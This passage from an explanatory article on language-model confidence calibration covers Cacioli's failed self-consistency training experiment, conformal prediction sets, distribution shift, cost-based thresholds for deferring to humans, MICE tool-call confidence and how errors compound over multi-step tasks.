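The gains were uneven. Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, but training may not reach that minimum. The method can also help with closed models. A Llama model trained to rate GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

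A failed experiment by Cacioli shows how much the choice of examples matters. He wanted Gemma 3 4B to state in one answer what ten samples would reveal. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he drew ten samples and turned the number of right ones into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. (He calls this self-consistency, but counting right answers takes an answer key, which measuring agreement doesn't.)

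Before running the experiment, he registered a plan to leave out every question whose most common answer was wrong, so that the model wouldn't learn falsehoods. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The model learned to state 95% almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and under the registered plan the study had to stop.

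Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, a change he labels exploratory. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the new model produced only two confidence scores, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy was still about 7.5 points below the original model's. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it scored at 5% and on 77.1% of those it scored at 95%. A user could correct the scores by reading 5% as 22% and 95% as 77%, but with only two scores they couldn't tell which answers were nearly certain and which were only likely.

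### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the ranking method that Xie and colleagues used to decide when to stop a model's reasoning, can also choose a set of answers. Suppose a developer wants sets that contain the correct answer to a multiple-choice question at least 90% of the time. The developer runs the model on 99 questions with known answers, ranks the probabilities it gives to the correct options from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th as the threshold. For each new question, the set contains every option whose probability is at least the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct option, by the same ranking argument as before.

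Suppose the 90th value is 0.15. If the model gives the options of a new question probabilities of 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the set contains only the first. If it gives them 0.40, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, the set contains the first three. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. But if a model often gives the correct option very little probability, the threshold falls and the sets grow. They may then include every option, which makes them useless to the user.

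The 90% is an average over similar questions, not the probability that a particular set is right. Suppose half of the sets contain all four options, so they are always right, and the other half contain one option, which is correct 80% of the time. Coverage is 90%, but someone who sees a single option and assumes it is 90% likely to be correct is overconfident. The 90% is also an average over possible choices of the 99 marked questions. For any one choice, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, or by about 1 point with 999 marked questions.

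Open-ended questions are harder because nobody can list every possible answer. A program can sample candidates from the model and keep those that pass a threshold, but if no sample is correct, the resulting set won't contain the correct answer at any threshold. The program then has to abstain or accept lower coverage.

### When the questions change

Recalibration and conformal prediction both assume that new questions resemble the marked ones. Suppose 60% of the marked questions are easy and 40% are hard. Among answers with a confidence of 0.9, 80% are right on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. If the same mix of questions holds at that score, 64% of these answers are right overall. Suppose also that the conformal sets contain the correct option for 98% of the easy questions and 78% of the hard ones, which gives 90% overall.

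| Questions in use | Corrected confidence | Actually right | Coverage of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the marked ones | 0.64 | 64% | 90% |
| Only easy ones | 0.64 | 80% | 98% |
| Only hard ones | 0.64 | 40% | 78% |

Neither method gives any sign that something has changed. The program still reports 0.64 and still promises 90%.

Ma and colleagues fitted corrections on one test and applied them to another. For Llama-3.1-8B, an isotonic correction fitted on the easier GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. The model was overconfident on both tests, and far more so on GSMHard. The mild correction from GSM8K therefore helped somewhat on GSMHard, while the strong correction from GSMHard lowered confidence too much on GSM8K.

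Reusing a temperature on a different model can harm calibration more than reusing it on different questions. Qwen3-4B needed a temperature of 3.90 on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B needed 1.82. Applying Qwen's temperature to Llama raised Llama's ECE from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama's accuracy on the test was also 0.824, and the two would match if its corrected confidence were close to zero for every answer. The high temperature probably spread Llama's probability over its whole vocabulary of tokens, leaving almost none for the answer it chose.

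### From a score to a decision

A confidence score helps with a decision only once someone has decided how bad each outcome would be. Suppose acting on a right answer costs nothing, acting on a wrong one costs E, and handing the case to a person costs D. If the answer is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)E on average. This is less than D when

p > 1 − D/E

If a wrong refund costs a shop $50 and a check by an employee costs $6, the program should issue a refund on its own only when the probability that the refund is correct is above 0.88. If a check costs more than an error, the program should always act without one. The same reasoning applies to benchmarks that penalize wrong answers, where the model can say "I don't know" instead of asking an employee.

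Poor calibration makes this rule expensive. A program that treats the stated 0.9 as the true probability will issue the refund. If only 64% of such answers are right, each refund costs $18 on average, three times as much as the check. With the corrected score of 0.64, the program sends the case to the employee.

If the number of answers that can be checked is fixed, only the order of the confidence scores matters, not their calibration. Someone with time to review 100 answers should review the 100 with the lowest scores. Li and colleagues tested a version of this by having GPT-4o revise the 100 to 400 answers about which a Llama model was least confident. Choosing those answers by the trained confidence scores instead of the original ones raised the final accuracy on HotpotQA by up to 9.3% with the same number of revisions.

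### Confidence in tool calls

Many programs let a language model write tool calls, which are commands that another program runs. The harm from a wrong call can range from looking up the wrong tennis player to deleting a user's files. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives a right call 1 point and no call 0 points, and subtracts one-ninth of a point, 1 point or 9 points for a wrong call. Like benchmark penalties, these penalties set the confidence needed to run a call, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively.

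MICE uses the network's internal activity to estimate the chance that a tool call is right. It decodes each intermediate layer into a provisional version of the call and measures how similar that version is to the final one. The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually over many layers may be more reliable than one that changes sharply near the end. A small classifier combines these similarities with the call's token probability to produce the estimate.

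The researchers trained it on 1,500 marked calls to 50 tools, separately for each of three Llama models with 3 or 8 billion weights. They compared it with the raw token probability and with the same probability after recalibration on marked calls.

The raw probability was badly calibrated, with errors of 0.184 to 0.312 on a smoothed version of ECE. When the penalty for a wrong call was 9 points, relying on the raw probability lost the smallest model about 1.5 points per call. Recalibration reduced the calibration error to 0.05 or less and prevented those losses, but with the same penalty, relying on the recalibrated score earned about 0 points, the same as never making a call.

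The better version of MICE had about the same calibration error as the recalibrated score, but it scored 0.07 to 0.10 points more per call when the penalty for an error was 1 point, and 0.01 to 0.02 more when it was 9. Since the calibration was similar, the difference must come from better separation of right calls from wrong ones. At the highest penalty, the gain for the smallest model wasn't statistically significant. At the lowest penalty, all the methods did about equally well, because running nearly every call is then close to the best policy.

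For tools that the classifier hadn't seen in training, MICE did no better than recalibrated token probabilities. Subramani and colleagues point out that MICE requires access to a model's internal layers, which rules out most of the strongest models, and that they tested it on only one set of tool calls.

### Tasks with many steps

A task such as booking a trip may take dozens of tool calls, and one mistake can spoil the result. LeCun's formula for tokens applies to steps too. If a task has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, all of them succeed with probability

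0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61

To have a 90% chance of completing a 50-step task, each step would need a 99.8% chance of success. Small calibration errors also build up over the steps. If steps with a confidence of 0.99 actually succeed 98% of the time, the ECE is only 0.01, but the chance of completing the task is 36% instead of 61%.

As with tokens, failures may cluster, for instance when a model misunderstands the user's request. Every row of this table has an average success rate of 99% per step.

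| How failures occur over 50 steps | All steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same task | 50% |
| Independently | 61% |
| Only in 5% of tasks, where each step fails 20% of the time | 95% |
| All together, in 1% of tasks | 99% |

The average success rate of the steps therefore isn't enough to determine the success rate of the task, which could be anywhere between 50% and 99%. A developer could measure how often each step succeeds when all the earlier ones have, but it is simpler to mark whole tasks as successes or failures. The developer can then multiply the step scores to get a raw score for the task, and correct it with Platt scaling or isotonic regression. If tasks with a raw score near 0.61 succeed 90% of the time, the corrected score is 0.90. This correction accounts for the dependence between steps only as long as new tasks are similar to the ones used to fit it.

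### Checks before using a score as a probability

A user who wants to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct needs answers from the same task that have been marked right or wrong, with roughly the same mix of easy and hard questions. If the score will guide decisions about a particular group of cases, such as rare diseases or contracts in another language, the user should check that group separately, because scores can be accurate on average but far off for that group.

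The marked answers used to fit the correction should come from the model version whose scores are being corrected. A company may update a model it offers online, and a correction fitted to the old version may not suit the new one. A user who keeps a fixed set of marked questions can repeat the test after each update.

The prompt, the temperature and the rule for marking answers also have to stay the same. Kim and Kang found that changing only the text before an answer could change which of two confidence scores looked better calibrated.

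The number of marked cases needed depends on the decision. If 64% of 50 answers with the same score are right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 51% to 77%. With 400 answers, the range narrows to about 59% to 69%. To be 95% confident that answers above a score threshold are right at least 95% of the time, a user needs to check 59 of them and find no errors. For at least 99% accuracy, the number rises to 299. If only one answer in five scores above the threshold, collecting those 299 means running the model on about 1,500 questions.
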